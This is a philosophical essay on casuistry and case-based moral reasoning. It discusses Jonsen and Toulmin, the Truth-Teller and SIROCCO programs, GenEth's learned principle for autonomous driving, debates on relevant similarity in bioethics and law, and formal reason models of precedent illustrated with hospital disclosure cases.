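Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended this method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). They argued that people are surer of paradigm cases than of any moral theory. Almost everyone is certain that killing an innocent person for no reason is wrong. Utilitarians explain this by the suffering the killing causes and Kantians by the disrespect it shows for a person, but both would revise their theory before giving up the verdict. If a justification should move from the more certain to the less certain, it should start from the paradigm case.

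Jonsen and Toulmin held that practical arguments work differently from theoretical ones. A conclusion in geometry follows from the axioms by logic alone, whereas a good ethical argument draws on experience of what has resolved similar problems. Aristotle called the skill this requires *phronēsis*, or practical wisdom. Jonsen and Toulmin therefore called ethics a practical art and rejected the idea of a "moral geometry".

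The point about certainty is persuasive for paradigms, but people need help with cases like Debbie's instead, and they become less confident the more a case differs from the paradigm. Casuists accept this and claim only that the same verdict probably holds when two cases are alike in the ways that matter. Critics reply that nobody can tell which similarities matter without already having a principle.

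*Cases and Judgments in Ethical Reasoning* (1992), a doctoral dissertation on Brody, Jonsen and Toulmin, finds that virtually any approach to ethics should accept many of the casuists' claims, and that casuists and theorists differ on these points mainly in emphasis. But it also finds limitations in both versions of casuistry that call for a larger role for general norms. Its own model gives neither norms nor case verdicts absolute priority. This model fits the argument from certainty better than casuistry does, because the argument shows only that some verdicts on cases are more secure than any theory. A hesitant verdict about Debbie might reasonably give way to a norm that has survived many other tests.

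### Comparing two dilemmas: Truth-Teller

Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley, of the University of Pittsburgh, turned part of the casuists' method into a computer program, Truth-Teller, which compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. They chose the subject because people have to argue for their decisions in such dilemmas but cannot prove them correct (*Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, 1995). They also thought people find it hard to combine very abstract knowledge, such as principles, with the details of a case.

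Their model was a procedure by the medical ethicist Carson Strong. The reasoner lists the principles and duties that bear on the problem, the possible actions, and the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type differ. For each action, he finds a paradigm case where that action would be right. He then asks which paradigm the new case is closest to. For example, he would compare the frightened woman who refused the antibiotic with the patient who refused on religious grounds and with the man who feared needles. Truth-Teller makes only the kind of comparison needed for this last step. It does not choose the paradigms or recommend an action.

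The program cannot read a story, so it takes as input a structured description of two cases. The description lists the people involved, their relationships, the actions open to the person who must decide, and the reasons for each action. There are about 80 types of relationship to choose from. The reasons form a hierarchy under four headings taken from the philosopher Sissela Bok: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm.

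In the first of a pair of cases, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell his client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. In the other, Terry coaches a children's baseball team and discovers halfway through the season that his star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit. He must decide whether to ignore this.

Truth-Teller first *aligns* the cases by matching reasons that are the same or fall under the same heading. It matches the client's right to know about Victor's inexperience with the other teams' right, in Terry's case, to a game played by the rules, because both fall under fairness. It finds no match in Victor's case for Terry's wish to set children an example of honesty.

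It then *qualifies* the reasons by attaching tags that affect their strength. The matched reasons receive these:

| Tag | Victor: disclosing inexperience | Terry: keeping to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trust expected | High | Average |
| Duty expected | High | Average |
| Supported by an ethical principle | Yes | Yes |
| Altruistic | Yes | Yes |
| Seriousness of the consequences | Average | Average |

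One reason counts as stronger than another if its consequences are more serious, or if it ranks higher on at least one of the other four tags and lower on none. Victor's reason is stronger because a client relies on a lawyer more than opposing players rely on a coach. If Terry's reason had been altruistic and Victor's selfish, neither would have been stronger, because the program cannot weigh trust against altruism.

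As McLaren and Ashley print it, this definition allows two reasons to each be stronger than the other. Suppose one reason for telling the truth is that a stranger's life depends on it, and another is that a friend's savings depend on it. The reasons otherwise differ only in that the friend expects more trust. The stranger's reason is stronger because more is at stake, but the friend's is also stronger because it ranks higher on trust and equally on the other three tags. The contradiction would disappear if the seriousness of the consequences were added to the tags on which a stronger reason must not rank lower.

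In the *marshalling* phase, the program selects the points worth mentioning, and in the *interpretation* phase it turns them into English. Its text on Victor and Terry first states that both have a fairness reason to tell the truth and something to gain by silence. It then gives arguments for each having the stronger reason to tell the truth. For Victor, it cites his client's trust. For Terry, it cites the example he would set to children, the probably small advantage of keeping Sammie, and the fact that all his reasons for honesty are principled and unselfish, whereas Victor might also tell the truth to earn his client's goodwill.

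The program's last argument is poor because it does not separate the merits of an action from the merits of the person's motives. Victor's hope of goodwill may make him less admirable, but it does not weaken his client's right to know.

The program varies how it compares cases. In another comparison, a wanted murderer who has killed two of his three former wives asks Josh where the third one lives. Truth-Teller reports that the stakes make this case difficult to compare with Victor's. It lists the danger to the woman's life first, then Victor's less serious reasons, without ranking the two men's cases for honesty.

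### What the ethicists thought of the comparisons

Five ethicists graded Truth-Teller's comparisons from 1 to 10, as if they were short answers by undergraduates. In the first experiment, they read 20 of the program's texts about randomly selected pairs of cases, plus two texts written by a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor. They knew that people had written some of the texts, but not which ones. In the second experiment, they graded five more of the program's texts as a set, each comparing Victor's case with a different one.

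| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by the program | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 by people | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 by the program on Victor's case | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

The better human text averaged about 9. The other, by subtraction, averaged roughly 7 on each of the three measures, and two of the program's texts scored higher than it on all of them. McLaren and Ashley conclude that the program makes mostly reasonable comparisons, though not as good as people's. They suggest that graders noticed the program's sensitivity to context more easily when they saw one case compared with several others, which would partly explain the higher grades in the second experiment.

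They acknowledge that their comparison of the program with people is weak. Two human texts are too few, and nobody wrote about the same pairs as the program. One of the five graders was Strong, whose procedure had served as their model. The program's stilted prose may also have shown the graders which texts it wrote, although they had instructions to ignore awkward wording.

Several graders complained that Truth-Teller never tested hypothetical changes to the facts. A person comparing Victor with Terry, for example, might wonder whether the answer would change if Victor planned to consult an experienced colleague. Graders also questioned some of the program's broad matches, such as pairing professional status with money because both are benefits. McLaren and Ashley wondered whether people usually look for exact matches when they think about ethical dilemmas.

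The grades measure how well the program compares cases, because it gives no verdicts to grade. They also bear on the Andersons' claim that reasoning from cases yields no distillation. Truth-Teller's text names the relevant features and gives some of the relations between them, such as that a duty to disclose is stronger where one person relies heavily on another. But McLaren and Ashley had written those relations into the program beforehand, so it applied them to the two cases rather than finding them there.

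### Finding precedents: SIROCCO

Truth-Teller needs someone to supply both cases, but a person with a new problem often does not know which old cases to look at. McLaren's later program, SIROCCO, addresses this in engineering ethics, where the US National Society of Professional Engineers publishes a code and its ethics board's opinions on particular cases.

In 1990 the board considered the case of an engineer hired by a landlord's lawyer. Tenants were suing the landlord over defects in their building, and the engineer found structural faults that put the tenants in immediate danger. The lawyer told him to keep this confidential because of the lawsuit, and he did. The code requires engineers to put public safety first and also to protect their clients' confidential information. A year earlier, the board had judged an engineer who learned that an apartment building had dangerous electrical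 and mechanical faults. He had promised the owner confidentiality, so he did not report them to any public authority. The board found that both engineers had acted unethically.

An engineer in the position of the landlord's expert could use SIROCCO to search for both provisions of the code and the earlier opinion. *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO* (McLaren and Ashley, 1999) describes it as a system for retrieving "operationalized" cases and codes, in which experts have tied general provisions to specific facts. The user describes the new case in a restricted language that records who did what and in what order. The program first looks for past cases that share many of the same facts, then compares the best candidates more closely. It suggests provisions and precedents based on the links that the board made between facts and provisions in those cases.

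SIROCCO performs the retrieval step of case-based reasoning and leaves the reuse of the old verdict to a person. An engineer who received the two provisions and the earlier opinion would still have to decide whether to warn the tenants.

In *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (2003), McLaren tested whether the experts' links between provisions and facts improve SIROCCO's suggestions. In an ablation experiment, the full program was better than a version without these links at predicting which principles and past cases were relevant to new problems. It also outperformed a program that searched the full text of the cases without using the links. This supports the idea that past applications of a principle help predict where it will be relevant, but it does not show that they are enough to settle what the principle requires.

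### Principles defined by their cases

McLaren worked this way because he thought abstract principles were too *open-textured* to apply by deduction, meaning that they have clear instances but no fixed boundary. "Put public safety first" plainly covers a building about to collapse, but its wording does not determine whether it covers a handrail that is slightly too low. McLaren observed that when experts explain a decision, they often link a principle to particular facts, and that these links give the principle its meaning.

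He called this *extensional* definition, which lists the things a term covers, whereas an intensional definition gives the condition they must meet. The intensional definition of the prime numbers below 10 is the whole numbers from 2 to 9 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves, and the extensional definition is 2, 3, 5 and 7. After the board's two decisions, the definition of putting public safety first includes reporting a dangerous building even when a client wants silence, and each further decision adds to it.

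The Andersons argue that nobody could write out the better action for every pair of actions, which in these terms is a reason to define ethical preference intensionally. The board's decisions are not a complete list either, so "definition" is a loose term for them. Two decisions about dangerous buildings do not determine what to do about a handrail, whereas the list 2, 3, 5 and 7 is enough to show that 9 is not prime because it contains every prime below 10.

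The six driving cases illustrate both approaches to one duty, respecting the driver's autonomy. Defined extensionally, this duty includes leaving her in control when she moves into a clear lane to avoid an object or speeds to get a passenger to hospital, but not when she weaves about or speeds for no apparent reason. Suppose a driver is slightly over the speed limit because her father is dying in hospital and she wants to say goodbye. Like the driver with the passenger, she is rushing to a hospital, but nobody's life depends on her arrival. Someone reasoning from cases has to decide how much that difference matters.

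The five-clause principle learned by GenEth gives an answer once the case has scores. If missing the farewell does not count as harm, the differentials for taking control are (0, 0, −2, 2, 0), and the car should take over under the clause on speeding. If missing it counts as harm to the same degree as in the original hospital case, the harm differential becomes −2 and the car should not take over. The deduction is trivial in both versions, but deciding whether a lost farewell counts as that much harm is difficult, and the principle does not settle it.

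*Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011), a chapter in a collection the Andersons edited, goes too far when it concludes that first-order logic, the standard formal language of logicians, is not applicable because abstract ethical principles resist formal deduction. The driving principle can be applied by deduction once someone has put numbers on the features. Open texture affects the earlier step of choosing those numbers, and a program that learns rules depends on a person for that step as much as SIROCCO depends on its board.

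### Do doctors reason from cases?

Casuists in medical ethics also argue from how doctors diagnose patients. They say that doctors compare a patient with others they have seen or read about, rather than simply deducing a diagnosis from biology, and that medical ethics should work the same way. Rubeis and Steger distinguish the claim that a method of medical ethics should resemble clinical decision-making from the claim that casuistry does resemble it. They reject the second claim.

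They rely first on an account from the psychology of diagnosis, in which doctors reason in two ways. When symptoms are clear and typical, a doctor quickly recognises the pattern from experience. When they are not, she collects more data and tests one explanation against another. A headache felt all over the head, for example, has too many possible causes to be diagnosed by recognition alone. Casuists recommend comparison with earlier cases for uncertain and ambiguous problems, but on this account doctors stop relying on it when they face such problems.

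They also cite two changes in medicine. Evidence-based medicine ranks controlled trials, and analyses that pool many trials, above an individual doctor's experience. Shared decision-making gives the patient an active part in choosing the treatment. Casuists, by contrast, trust a wise and experienced judge, and even those who value the patient's preferences treat them as one more circumstance for that judge to consider.

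Casuistry is slow, explicit work that other people can check. The objection about psychology treats it as quick, intuitive recognition, which a casuist should deny. Rubeis and Steger themselves describe its first step as a "meticulous" account of the circumstances. Jonsen's ethicist sets out the facts and maxims, orders a series of cases and explains where the new one belongs. Truth-Teller compares cases tag by tag. A doctor puzzled by a headache may also compare it with published cases as part of her investigation.

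Evidence-based medicine can use trials to show how often an antibiotic saves a patient's toes, which the nurse needs to know, but a trial cannot show whether he should ask a frightened woman to reconsider. Rubeis and Steger acknowledge that evidence-based medicine is disputed, partly because its generalisations can be hard to apply to individual patients, and that some writers see casuistry as a remedy.

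Their point about patients is stronger, because a method that relies on one wise judge can easily exclude the patient. But this objection is about who compares the cases, and a doctor and a patient can compare them together. The woman with the infected foot might find it useful to hear about someone who was afraid of an injection and was later glad to have had it, and she might explain why her own fear is different.

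Rubeis and Steger show that casuists cannot base their method's authority on medicine, because much of medicine does not work by analogy. But Jonsen and Toulmin's argument from the certainty of paradigm cases does not depend on casuistry resembling medicine.

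## Whether judging by similarity already needs a principle

Anyone who decides a case by precedent has to think that the new case resembles the old one in a way that matters. Critics of casuistry believe this is enough to show that precedents cannot do the work alone. Their argument has four steps:

- Any two cases are alike in countless respects.
- A likeness carries a verdict from one case to the other only if it is morally relevant.
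- To call a likeness relevant is to say that it matters in other cases too.
- So reasoning from precedent rests on something general, which people had better state.

If the argument works, the nurse who thought of the man with the needles was already relying on a rule, and the Andersons are right to want that rule written down.

### Testing the steps

The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a version of the first step in the 1960s. Suppose that every possible group of things counts as a respect in which its members are alike. Any two of the six driving cases appear together in 2⁴ = 16 groups, because each of the other four cases can be in or out. Every pair is therefore alike in 16 respects, and no pair is more alike than another. Watanabe called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, because by this count a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

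People notice some similarities at once and never think of the rest, instead of comparing things by counting groups. But the similarities they notice first may be irrelevant to the verdict. In Cases 3 and 5, a roadside camera would show much the same thing, a speeding car. Only the driver in Case 3 has a passenger who needs a hospital, so the right response is to leave that driver in control and to take over in Case 5.

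In Case 4 the driver brakes for a bale of hay even though another vehicle is close behind, and in Case 6 the driver fails to brake for a person. These look like opposite mistakes, yet in both cases the car should take control because somebody will otherwise get hurt. Cases can look alike and need different verdicts, or look different and need the same one, so it is hard to deny that a verdict carries over only between cases that are alike in relevant ways.

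The trouble starts with the claim that a relevant likeness must matter in other cases too, because this can mean at least three things. Someone who leaves the driver alone in Case 3 because of the sick passenger might be committed to any of these:

- The car should leave any driver alone whose situation matches this one in every respect that matters.
- A passenger who urgently needs a hospital always counts in favour of leaving the driver alone.
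- An emergency of a certain seriousness justifies a certain amount of speeding.

Few philosophers would reject the first commitment, but it gives almost no guidance, since a complete description of Case 3 would satisfy it. The second has more content, and holists about reasons reject it because they think a feature can count for an action in one case and against it in another. Only the third is a principle in the Andersons' sense, a statement of which combinations of features make one action better. A person can be certain about Case 3 and fairly sure that sick passengers always matter without knowing how much speeding a sick passenger justifies. The argument from relevant similarity gives her no reason to think she must have a principle of this kind.

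### Arras and Beauchamp against the casuists

John Arras used this argument in bioethics in *Principles and Particularity* (1994), against casuists who claim to do without principles. A casuist has to decide which line of precedents a new case belongs to, and Arras holds that she can do this only with norms of moral relevance, "whether implicit or explicit". He calls the alternative "immaculate perception", the idea that people can see what is morally essential in a case without any general ideas.

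In one of his examples, the medical director of a nursing home wants to find out why patients with Alzheimer's disease refuse to eat, but the patients cannot give informed consent. The paradigm of wrongful research is the work of the Nazi doctors who chilled prisoners to death, also without consent. A casuist compares the two cases by asking who the subjects are, what the researchers do to them, and where and when. The director would film patients at meals in a regulated home, with their families' agreement and an ethics committee's oversight. These differences might justify approving the study, even though the paradigm seems to require consent without exception.

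The casuist's questions have many true but irrelevant answers, such as the number of windows in the dining room. Arras is right that the casuist ignores the windows and focuses on the ethics committee because she already has some idea of what makes research wrong. But that idea is a list of things that matter, including consent, danger and independent oversight. She still has to judge whether safety and oversight make up for the missing consent in this particular home, because the list doesn't settle that.

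Tom Beauchamp's *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, an article in the same journal issue, starts from the gap between facts and values. Suppose that one person cannot survive without another's bone marrow. A casuist cannot conclude from this fact, however many others she adds, that the second person ought to donate. She also needs a value premise, such as Beauchamp's "everyone ought to help others survive through bone marrow transplant donations".

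A casuist starts from verdicts as well as facts, because a settled case includes both. In 1978, Robert McFall of Pennsylvania asked a court to make his cousin, David Shimp, give him bone marrow. The judge called Shimp's refusal morally indefensible but did not order the donation. Someone who shares the judge's moral view can use it to judge a woman who refuses to donate marrow to her sister. That view is already a value premise, but it is about Shimp in particular, so a person can hold it while doubting the much more demanding claim that everyone ought to donate marrow.

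Beauchamp has a better argument, which Arras also makes. The verdict on Shimp doesn't settle whether it mattered that he was a cousin, that the risk to him was small or that McFall would otherwise die. Something outside the case has to settle this before we can apply the verdict to the two sisters. Beauchamp concludes that a norm of moral relevance must connect the cases, and that even choosing a paradigm means accepting the norms that extend it to other cases. He also warns that a casuist who starts from a bad analogy has no clear way of noticing the mistake, and so can misjudge a whole line of cases.

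### How much the casuists concede

Casuists disagree about whether judging by similarity already needs a principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* holds that casuistry needs something to guide it, and reports that Jonsen uses principles for this. For Jonsen, a paradigm is a case to which some principle applies especially clearly. Toulmin, his co-author, thought that principles only remind people of what was important in past decisions and justify nothing themselves.

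Arras replies to Toulmin that a principle can begin as a summary of past verdicts and still guide later ones. Doctors who have seen the damage done by gossip may conclude that one should keep patients' secrets unless there is a good reason not to. A new doctor who has seen none of that damage can still follow the principle. GenEth's clauses are summaries in this sense, and they decide new cases. But Arras has shown only that summaries can guide people, not whether the experienced doctors needed the summary before they could see that a particular piece of gossip was wrong.

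Beauchamp takes Jonsen's concession to mean that casuistry is the principles approach under another name. This claims too much, because the principles approach also lacks what the argument is meant to show casuists lack. Beauchamp's four principles have no fixed order of importance, and he accepts that when they conflict, people must use judgement because the principles cannot always settle the matter.

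Beauchamp's main remedy is *specification*, which means adding detail to a principle until it gives an answer. For example, a doctor who does research on her own patients owes them the best care and also owes future patients new knowledge. One specification forbids doctors with clinical duties from using their own patients as subjects. Another allows it if they tell the patients about both roles and any conflict of interest. Beauchamp would choose the version that fits better with his other norms and his firmest judgements, some of which are about cases. Arras objects that specification is only a new name for weighing one duty against another, because somebody still has to decide which exceptions to include.

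Carson Strong, whose procedure was the model for Truth-Teller, defended casuistry against the charge that casuists cannot explain their conclusions. A casuist who follows his procedure has already named the factors that put the new case closer to one paradigm than to another, so she can cite them as her grounds. Using at least two paradigms also makes the verdict less likely to depend on which one came to mind first. Strong also criticised the alternative, arguing in 2000 that specified principles give little practical help with detailed clinical cases.

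The woman with the infected foot shows how far Strong's method goes. Two of the relevant factors are how free the refusal is and how bad the harm would be. Her refusal is about as free as that of the man who feared needles, but he would have died, and she stands to lose two toes. The patient with the mild itch was also frightened, and the staff rightly left him alone. Her case therefore lies between two paradigms that are similar in freedom but differ in harm, and the casuist has to judge whether losing two toes is closer to dying or to having a mild itch.

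Most people would say it is serious enough to ask again, and few would claim to have worked this out from a rule. The casuist does use general ideas here, because she thinks freedom and harm matter and the drug's brand does not. Strong therefore accepts norms of relevance, but shows that a person can reason with them, and explain her reasoning, without a principle that ranks every combination of factors. How close a case lies to each paradigm also depends on how much each factor counts, so people who name the same factors can still disagree.

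### A steamboat, an inn and a sleeping car

Lawyers have had the same argument about analogy, using real decisions as examples. In 1896 New York's highest court heard the case of a man who had $160 stolen from his clothes while he slept in a locked cabin on a night boat to Albany. An innkeeper had to repay guests for such thefts even without having been careless, but railway companies owed less to passengers in sleeping cars. The court held that the boat was like an inn, because the passenger had paid for a private room for the same reasons as a hotel guest and the company had the same opportunity to rob him.

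Scott Brewer, a legal philosopher, argued in 1996 that a sound analogy of this kind always depends on a rule. In his account, the judge first thinks of a rule that would sort the known examples correctly. Here the rule might be that anyone who rents private rooms to sleeping customers must compensate them for thefts. She then asks whether there are good reasons for the rule, and revises it if there are not. Finally, she applies the rule to the boat by deduction.

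Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin go further in *Demystifying Legal Reasoning* (2008). They think judges can reason only by applying a rule that already binds them or by working out the best answer on moral and factual grounds, as anyone else would. On their view, a judge who "sees" that the boat is like an inn is either doing one of these without admitting it or has a hunch. The boat resembles both an inn and a train in countless respects, so similarity alone cannot bind her to either answer.

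Edward Levi had described a different process in 1949, in which judges first notice a similarity, then announce the rule they take to be inherent in the earlier case, and then apply it to the new one. He thought the rule changes as they apply it. In 1852, for example, New York's highest court held the maker of a mislabelled poison liable to a woman who had taken it, although her husband had bought it from a druggist. Later judges spoke of a rule about dangerous things, argued over whether it covered a scaffold and a coffee urn, and in 1916 extended it to a car with a defective wheel. Levi accepted that courts state rules, but denied that a fixed rule comes first and guides the comparison.

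In *Legal Reason* (2005), Lloyd Weinreb defended analogy more directly. He argued that a judge who knows the law and has some experience of life can tell that it matters what the passenger paid for and who could have prevented the theft, and that it does not matter whether the bed is on a boat. She does not need Brewer's rule for this, and any rule she writes down afterwards restates what she has already seen. Weinreb added that applying a rule also takes this kind of judgement. If the rule refers to a "private room", someone must decide whether a berth behind a curtain is one. A further rule defining private rooms would have terms of its own to interpret, so eventually someone must see that a term fits without relying on another rule.

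Brewer can accept much of this, because he does not claim that judges follow a rule in deciding which rule to consider first. That step takes imagination and experience, and it looks much like what Weinreb describes. They disagree about whether the judge has finished once she sees the likeness. Brewer has the stronger argument here, because experienced judges see likenesses that turn out to be superficial, and testing a stated rule is a good way to detect them.

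Alexander and Sherwin underrate how much one case can constrain judgement about another without a rule. Suppose a judge says that the steamboat is like a sleeping car because both carry passengers. A colleague might ask whether the owner of a hotel on a moored boat would owe the guests less once the boat cast off. She doesn't need a rule of her own to ask this. Brewer would say that her question exposes a bad rule in the judge's thinking, and Weinreb that it exposes a bad comparison, but either way the judge has to reconsider.

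### Three conclusions that the argument might support

People who use the argument tend to move between three conclusions: that a general criterion of relevance exists, that the judge has to know it, and that it ought to replace the cases.

The claim that a criterion exists is true but weak, because any consistent set of verdicts fits some general rule, and usually a great many. The four refusals on which Anderson and colleagues trained MedEthEx leave 14 of the 18 possible cases open. Each of the 14 could go either way, so 2¹⁴ = 16,384 complete rules agree with the four verdicts, most of them absurd. A nurse who has judged only those four cases is not following any particular one of these rules. The philosopher John Horty has worked out formally how earlier decisions can bind a later judge without fixing a complete rule. The Andersons also need a criterion short enough to write down and use,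 and the fact that some criterion exists does not show that a short one does.

Whether the judge has to know the criterion depends on what counts as knowing. English speakers say "a big red car" and find "a red big car" wrong, although few of them can state the rule for adjective order. They know the rule in the sense that their judgements follow a pattern linguists can describe, but they do not consult it. Arras allows for this when he says that norms of relevance may be implicit. *Cases and Judgments in Ethical Reasoning* likewise allows for intuitive judgements that build on general norms but go beyond them.

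GenEth's method gives the casuist some support. In the dialogue about reminding patients to take their medicine, the ethicist gave opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, and named the feature that distinguished them only after the program reported a contradiction. The ethicist may have had the feature clearly in mind from the start, but the procedure works just as well for somebody who is sure that two cases differ and cannot yet say how. A program that learns principles from verdicts would also be of little use if every verdict required the principle first.

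There are still good reasons to state whatever one can. A speaker rarely has to defend the order of her adjectives, but a nurse may have to explain to a patient's family why he asked the patient again. If he says he asked because she was afraid, the family can reply that she was not afraid but tired of hospitals. They can make this objection even if he does not state how much fear would be enough in every case.

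The cases remain useful after a criterion has been stated. The five-clause driving principle fits all six verdicts, but it also ranks staying in lane above swerving, even when staying means injuring someone. This fault is hard to see in the clause "lane ≥ 1" itself, but it becomes clear when someone applies the clause to a specific case, such as a car that has stopped suddenly ahead. If the cases had been discarded once the program had its principle, the people using it would have lost their best means of correcting it.

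### Noticing what matters

The discussion so far has covered only how to use the features of each case. Both methods also depend on a person having supplied those features. GenEth gets them from an ethicist, and Truth-Teller and SIROCCO take as input cases that a person has already translated into a restricted vocabulary. Arras writes that facts "do not come neatly labelled", and he illustrates this by telling one case twice.

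In the short version of the case, a man in a New York public hospital injects drugs and has HIV and drug-resistant tuberculosis. He insists on wandering the corridors, where he may infect others, and the hospital must decide whether to lock him in his room. This version has two possible actions and two main features, the danger to other people and the patient's liberty. A casuist would compare it with earlier quarantines, and a program like GenEth would need only a few numbers to represent it. Both would probably favour locking him in.

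A report on the case gives the longer version. Staff had promised the man a television and a telephone, and he first left his room to look for them when neither was connected. The room was very cold and the hospital was short of blankets. Nurses took away his clothes to stop him wandering, and a doctor had his hands and feet cuffed to the bed. He kept refusing one drug as a painful injection into a muscle but accepted it through a drip. The doctor in charge of him was pregnant, had no effective mask and had never spoken to him. The hospital then posted a guard at his door, at a cost of about $100,000 a year.

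These details add features that the short version lacks, such as the hospital's broken promises and its failure to protect its own staff. They also add possible actions, such as finding him a blanket and connecting the television before calling the guard. Arras reports that he began to cooperate when the hospital moved him to a warmer room with a working telephone. He still pulled out his drips some weeks later, according to the same account, so making him comfortable did not fully solve the problem. But a method that compares only "lock him in" with "let him wander" leaves out that option.

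Arras calls the skill of working out what a case is about *moral diagnosis*. He thinks no set of rules governs it, and that it also depends on who tells the story. The doctors and nurses would probably have given the short version, which leaves out their own part in the trouble. He recalls a dispute in an intensive care unit over a family's request to wind down treatment. Some staff objected that such a unit exists to treat people aggressively. His colleague Nancy Dubler suggested that the real question was how to give hospice care inside the unit, and both sides welcomed this. She had described the situation differently, without applying a better principle or finding a closer precedent.

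This weakens the argument from relevant similarity as a reason to prefer principles. If judging by cases has a problem because someone must already know what is relevant, judging by rule has the same problem, since a rule about harm is useless to a person who has not noticed any harm. GenEth can detect a missing feature only after someone has judged two cases that it cannot tell apart, and its lists of numbers do not record the blanket. A case library that keeps the full story has an advantage over one that stores only a list of features, because a later reader may see something in the story that the first reader missed.

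Many teachers now train by discussing cases together, which is meant to help them notice more. Vazquez and Webster, in *Case-Based Reasoning in Educational Ethics* (2024), criticise a popular version, by Meira Levinson and Jacob Fay, in which teachers discuss a detailed dilemma without first studying any ethical theory. They argue that this leaves "epistemic blinders", or limits on what the teachers can see in the case. Like-minded colleagues may all overlook the same consideration. Teachers may also come to think that every answer is as good as any other. Or they may talk past each other, as when two teachers agree to be neutral but one means avoiding politics in class and the other means presenting both sides.

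Vazquez and Webster take their remedy from the philosopher Barbara Herman, who holds that people learn *rules of moral salience* in childhood and from their communities. These rules direct attention to what needs moral thought, and people can revise them. Vazquez and Webster want teachers to study enough theory to question the rules they have inherited, but do not expect theory to supply ready-made answers. For instance, teachers might compare different accounts of equality before discussing a school that serves a single ethnic group.

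Vazquez and Webster's evidence is an imagined discussion among teachers about which topics are fit for a school debate. The discussion is believable, but they did not compare real groups with and without theory, so the size of the problem is unknown. Levinson and Fay also print responses to each case by people with different outlooks, which should bring in some of what a like-minded group would miss. Theory can also narrow attention, as Vazquez and Webster admit when they describe people who pick a theory off a menu and apply it mechanically. They mostly recommend a richer vocabulary for describing cases, which a casuist could use as readily as someone who works from principles.

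Most tests of moral judgement in language models do not check whether the model can notice what is morally relevant. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025. All but one of the papers asked for verdicts, and almost all the tests gave the model a short scenario in which the morally relevant features already stood out, as they do in the short version of the tuberculosis case. By their count, only one paper made the model pick out such features from a raw stream of information, and only three tested whether it could tell that it needed to know more.

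Snoswell and colleagues say that writing up a case in this way does 99% of the work for the model. The figure is rhetorical, as nobody has measured the share. Their survey, whose search ended in July 2025, describes what researchers have tested and does not show that models fail at the rest. A third of the papers examined how models weigh relevant features, but often only by changing a detail of the scenario and seeing whether the answer changed. This can show that a model responds to a feature once someone has written it into the case. To find out whether it would notice the missing blankets, a researcher would have to give it the whole hospital record and ask a much more open question than whether to lock the door.

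## What a precedent settles and what it leaves open

Suppose a hospital ethics committee has to decide whether Nora's doctors should tell her that her cancer has spread. She has asked to know. She also has to choose between two treatments, and the better choice depends on how far the cancer has spread. Her family objects because they want to protect her. The committee tells the doctors to inform her and gives her request as its reason.

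The next patient will differ from Nora in some way, so the committee's members need to know which later decisions they have already committed themselves to. Legal theorists and logicians have worked out exact answers, which show how much a settled case can determine about later ones without a principle that ranks every combination of factors.

### Cases that are at least as strong

The most cautious answer is *a fortiori reasoning*, which applies a precedent only where the new case is at least as strong in every relevant respect. Suppose Leo has also asked about his cancer and has the same choice of treatments, but his family doesn't object. Everything that favoured telling Nora also favours telling Leo, and the one reason against it is absent, so the committee must tell Leo too.

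Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, sets out the definition in terms of *factors*, which are facts that favour one side or the other. Write *a* for the patient having asked, *t* for the treatment choice and *f* for the family's objection. Let X⁺ be the factors in the settled case that favour its outcome and X⁻ the factors against it, and let Y⁺ and Y⁻ be the same for the new case. The new case is at least as strong if

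X⁺ ⊆ Y⁺ and Y⁻ ⊆ X⁻.

The sign ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Nora's case has {*a*, *t*} in favour of disclosure and {*f*} against. Leo's has {*a*, *t*} in favour and nothing against, so it meets both conditions.

Suppose Omar has asked about his illness and his family objects, but only one treatment is available. Because *t* is missing, his case is weaker than Nora's in one respect, so the precedent does not bind the committee. This is true even though the committee never mentioned the treatment choice when it explained its decision about Nora. Legal theorists call this the *result model* of precedent, because only the facts and the result count.

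Precedents can conflict even on this cautious reading. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which one plaintiff wins and another, whose case is stronger, loses. A third case can be at least as strong for the winning side of each precedent, so the court has to decide it both ways. If the committee told Nora and kept the truth from Leo, it would have made a mistake or left something out of its description of Leo.

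### Ranking the stated reason

Committees and courts usually give reasons for their decisions, but the result model does not use them. The legal philosopher Grant Lamond argued in *Do precedents create rules?* (2005) that a precedent is a decision on the balance of reasons in one case, and that later courts must treat that decision as correct. Horty's *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011) turned this idea into a formal theory, the *reason model*.

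In the reason model, a decision ranks its stated reason above the opposing factors that were present. More exactly, let R be the stated reason, made up of some of the factors in X⁺. The decision ranks every set V of favouring factors that includes R above every set U of opposing factors in X⁻, written U < V. A later decision is permissible if adding its rankings to the earlier ones does not put any two reasons each above the other.

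The committee's reason for telling Nora was {*a*}, so it ranked {*f*} below {*a*}. If it now wants to keep the truth from Omar, it has to give a reason, and the only one available is his family's objection. That would rank {*a*} below {*f*} and contradict the earlier decision. The committee must therefore tell Omar, although a fortiori reasoning left his case open.

Petra has also asked, and her family objects, but she has a history of severe depression, and her psychiatrist expects the news to cause her extreme distress (*d*). The committee may withhold the news if this expected distress is at least part of its reason. Ranking {*a*} below {*d*} is consistent with the decision in Nora's case, because nobody there was at risk of such distress. Lawyers call this *distinguishing* a precedent. The committee may also tell Petra, but it may not withhold the news solely because her family objects.

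| Patient | Factors for disclosure | Factors against | A fortiori reasoning | Reason model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | *a*, *t* | none | Must disclose | Must disclose |
| Omar | *a* | *f* | Open | Must disclose |
| Petra | *a* | *f*, *d* | Open | Open |

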